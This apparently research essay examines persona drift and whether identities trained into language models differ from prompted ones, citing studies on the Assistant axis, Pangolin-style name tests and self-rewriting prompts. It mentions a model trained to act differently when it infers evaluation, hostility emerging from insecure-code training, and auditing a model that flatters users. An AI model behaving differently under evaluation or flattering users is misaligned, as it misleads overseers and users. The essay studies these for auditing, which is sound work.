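Prompted personas also tend to fade in long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier research that found significant drift within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows, so attention gives it less weight. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that the eight-round result came from Llama 2 70B talking to itself, so the figure may not be typical of current models.

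*Point of Order* (2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned personas in long simulations of civic meetings. It measured how much each speaker's recognisability changed between early and late turns. Fine-tuning reduced the average change from 0.128 to 0.080, though the change was smaller in only 12 of 18 comparisons. After fine-tuning, speakers often became more recognisable as the meeting went on.

Training can make a model hold on to an identity given in its prompt. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, in conversations of 10 to 60 utterances, reinforcement learning kept models closest to their initial persona, while models trained by imitation tended to drift. One of its main measures compares each line with the persona in the prompt. Some of the fragility of prompted identities may therefore come from the models rather than from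 prompting itself.

Trained identities drift as well. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns without a system prompt. Their models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted a model's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous turn, so the drift looks more like a response to what the user has just written than like slow forgetting.

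### Is the trained assistant also a part?

Asking whether a model "really" takes itself to be Pangolin may be the wrong question if Claude is also a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the prompt "You are Pangolin" and months of post-training both influence which character the network simulates, but they differ in strength and in how long their effects last.

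The Assistant Axis already exists in base models, where it separates helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, from more spiritual ones. Post-training seems to have built the assistant from the helpful types. Marks and colleagues note that a model trained to write insecure code may start to express hostility to humans, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The network evidently distinguishes behaviour that belongs to the character from behaviour that is only part of a task the character has been given.

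If a developer trains a model to speak German only under "You are Pangolin", the model may learn that the prompt calls for German, and be less likely to speak it without the prompt. The school-play comparison predicts this, but none of these experiments tested it with a name.

Marks and colleagues count the Pangolin result in favour of their view that sentences about Pangolin are evidence about a character, which the network uses when it writes that character's lines. They also cite a case involving a model's own name, in which researchers trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that the model adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code only during evaluations. It then did so when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. This looks like a model with a trained identity applying a learned description to itself, but training on documents about a single model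 could also create a general link between evaluations and type hints that doesn't depend on the name.

The opposing view is that a trained identity is more than a long-lasting prompt, because weights are active in every context, including those that no prompt was written for. The best evidence for it comes from Marks and colleagues themselves. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that promised a probability problem, which Claude tends to prefer, if a coin came up heads, and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, the trained model leaned towards the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the base model usually gave both outcomes about the same probability.

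Here the model was writing the user's words, not speaking as the Assistant. A model that kept strictly to its role would have no reason to influence the coin. Something that post-training put into the weights affected text outside the Assistant role.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) offers weaker evidence of the same sort. Six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, starting from an empty one, and could end the process themselves. The results generally depended more on the model than on its assigned goal. Two Claude models ended the process themselves in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11%. Trained habits evidently survived repeated changes to the prompt, but a habit of stopping early doesn't show that a model has learned its own name.

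An identity trained into the weights is not active in every context. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as if they were part of a data file, rather than responding as an assistant and writing a poem. The weights were the same, but nothing in the text indicated that it was Claude's turn to speak.

The two views therefore differ more in terminology than in what they say about behaviour. On both views, training can make one character the default, and a prompt can temporarily replace it. The important question about a learned description is whether it has become attached to the default character or only to a role the model can play on request.

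### What a test with "You are Pangolin" measures

A model that answers in German under this prompt has learned the description and can act on it. But it might not use the description if its name were only in its weights. In the earlier formula $p \times c \times q$, the test measures only $q$, how well the model carries out the description once it has the name.

A positive result with the name in the prompt can therefore mislead an auditor in two ways. Suppose a model flatters users when its prompt says "You are PRISM-4 from Nexus Research". It might never do so without that line, because nothing else connects it to the documents about PRISM-4. Or the line might have weakened the model's trained identity, as the random names seem to have done to Claude, so that some of the flattery comes from that weakening rather than from anything the model read about PRISM-4.

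Failure is a little more informative. A model that can't act on the description even when the prompt gives it the name is unlikely to do so when it has to recall the name itself. The exception is a model that has learned the behaviour as a general habit, which it may show in ordinary conversations but not when someone asks it to be Pangolin.
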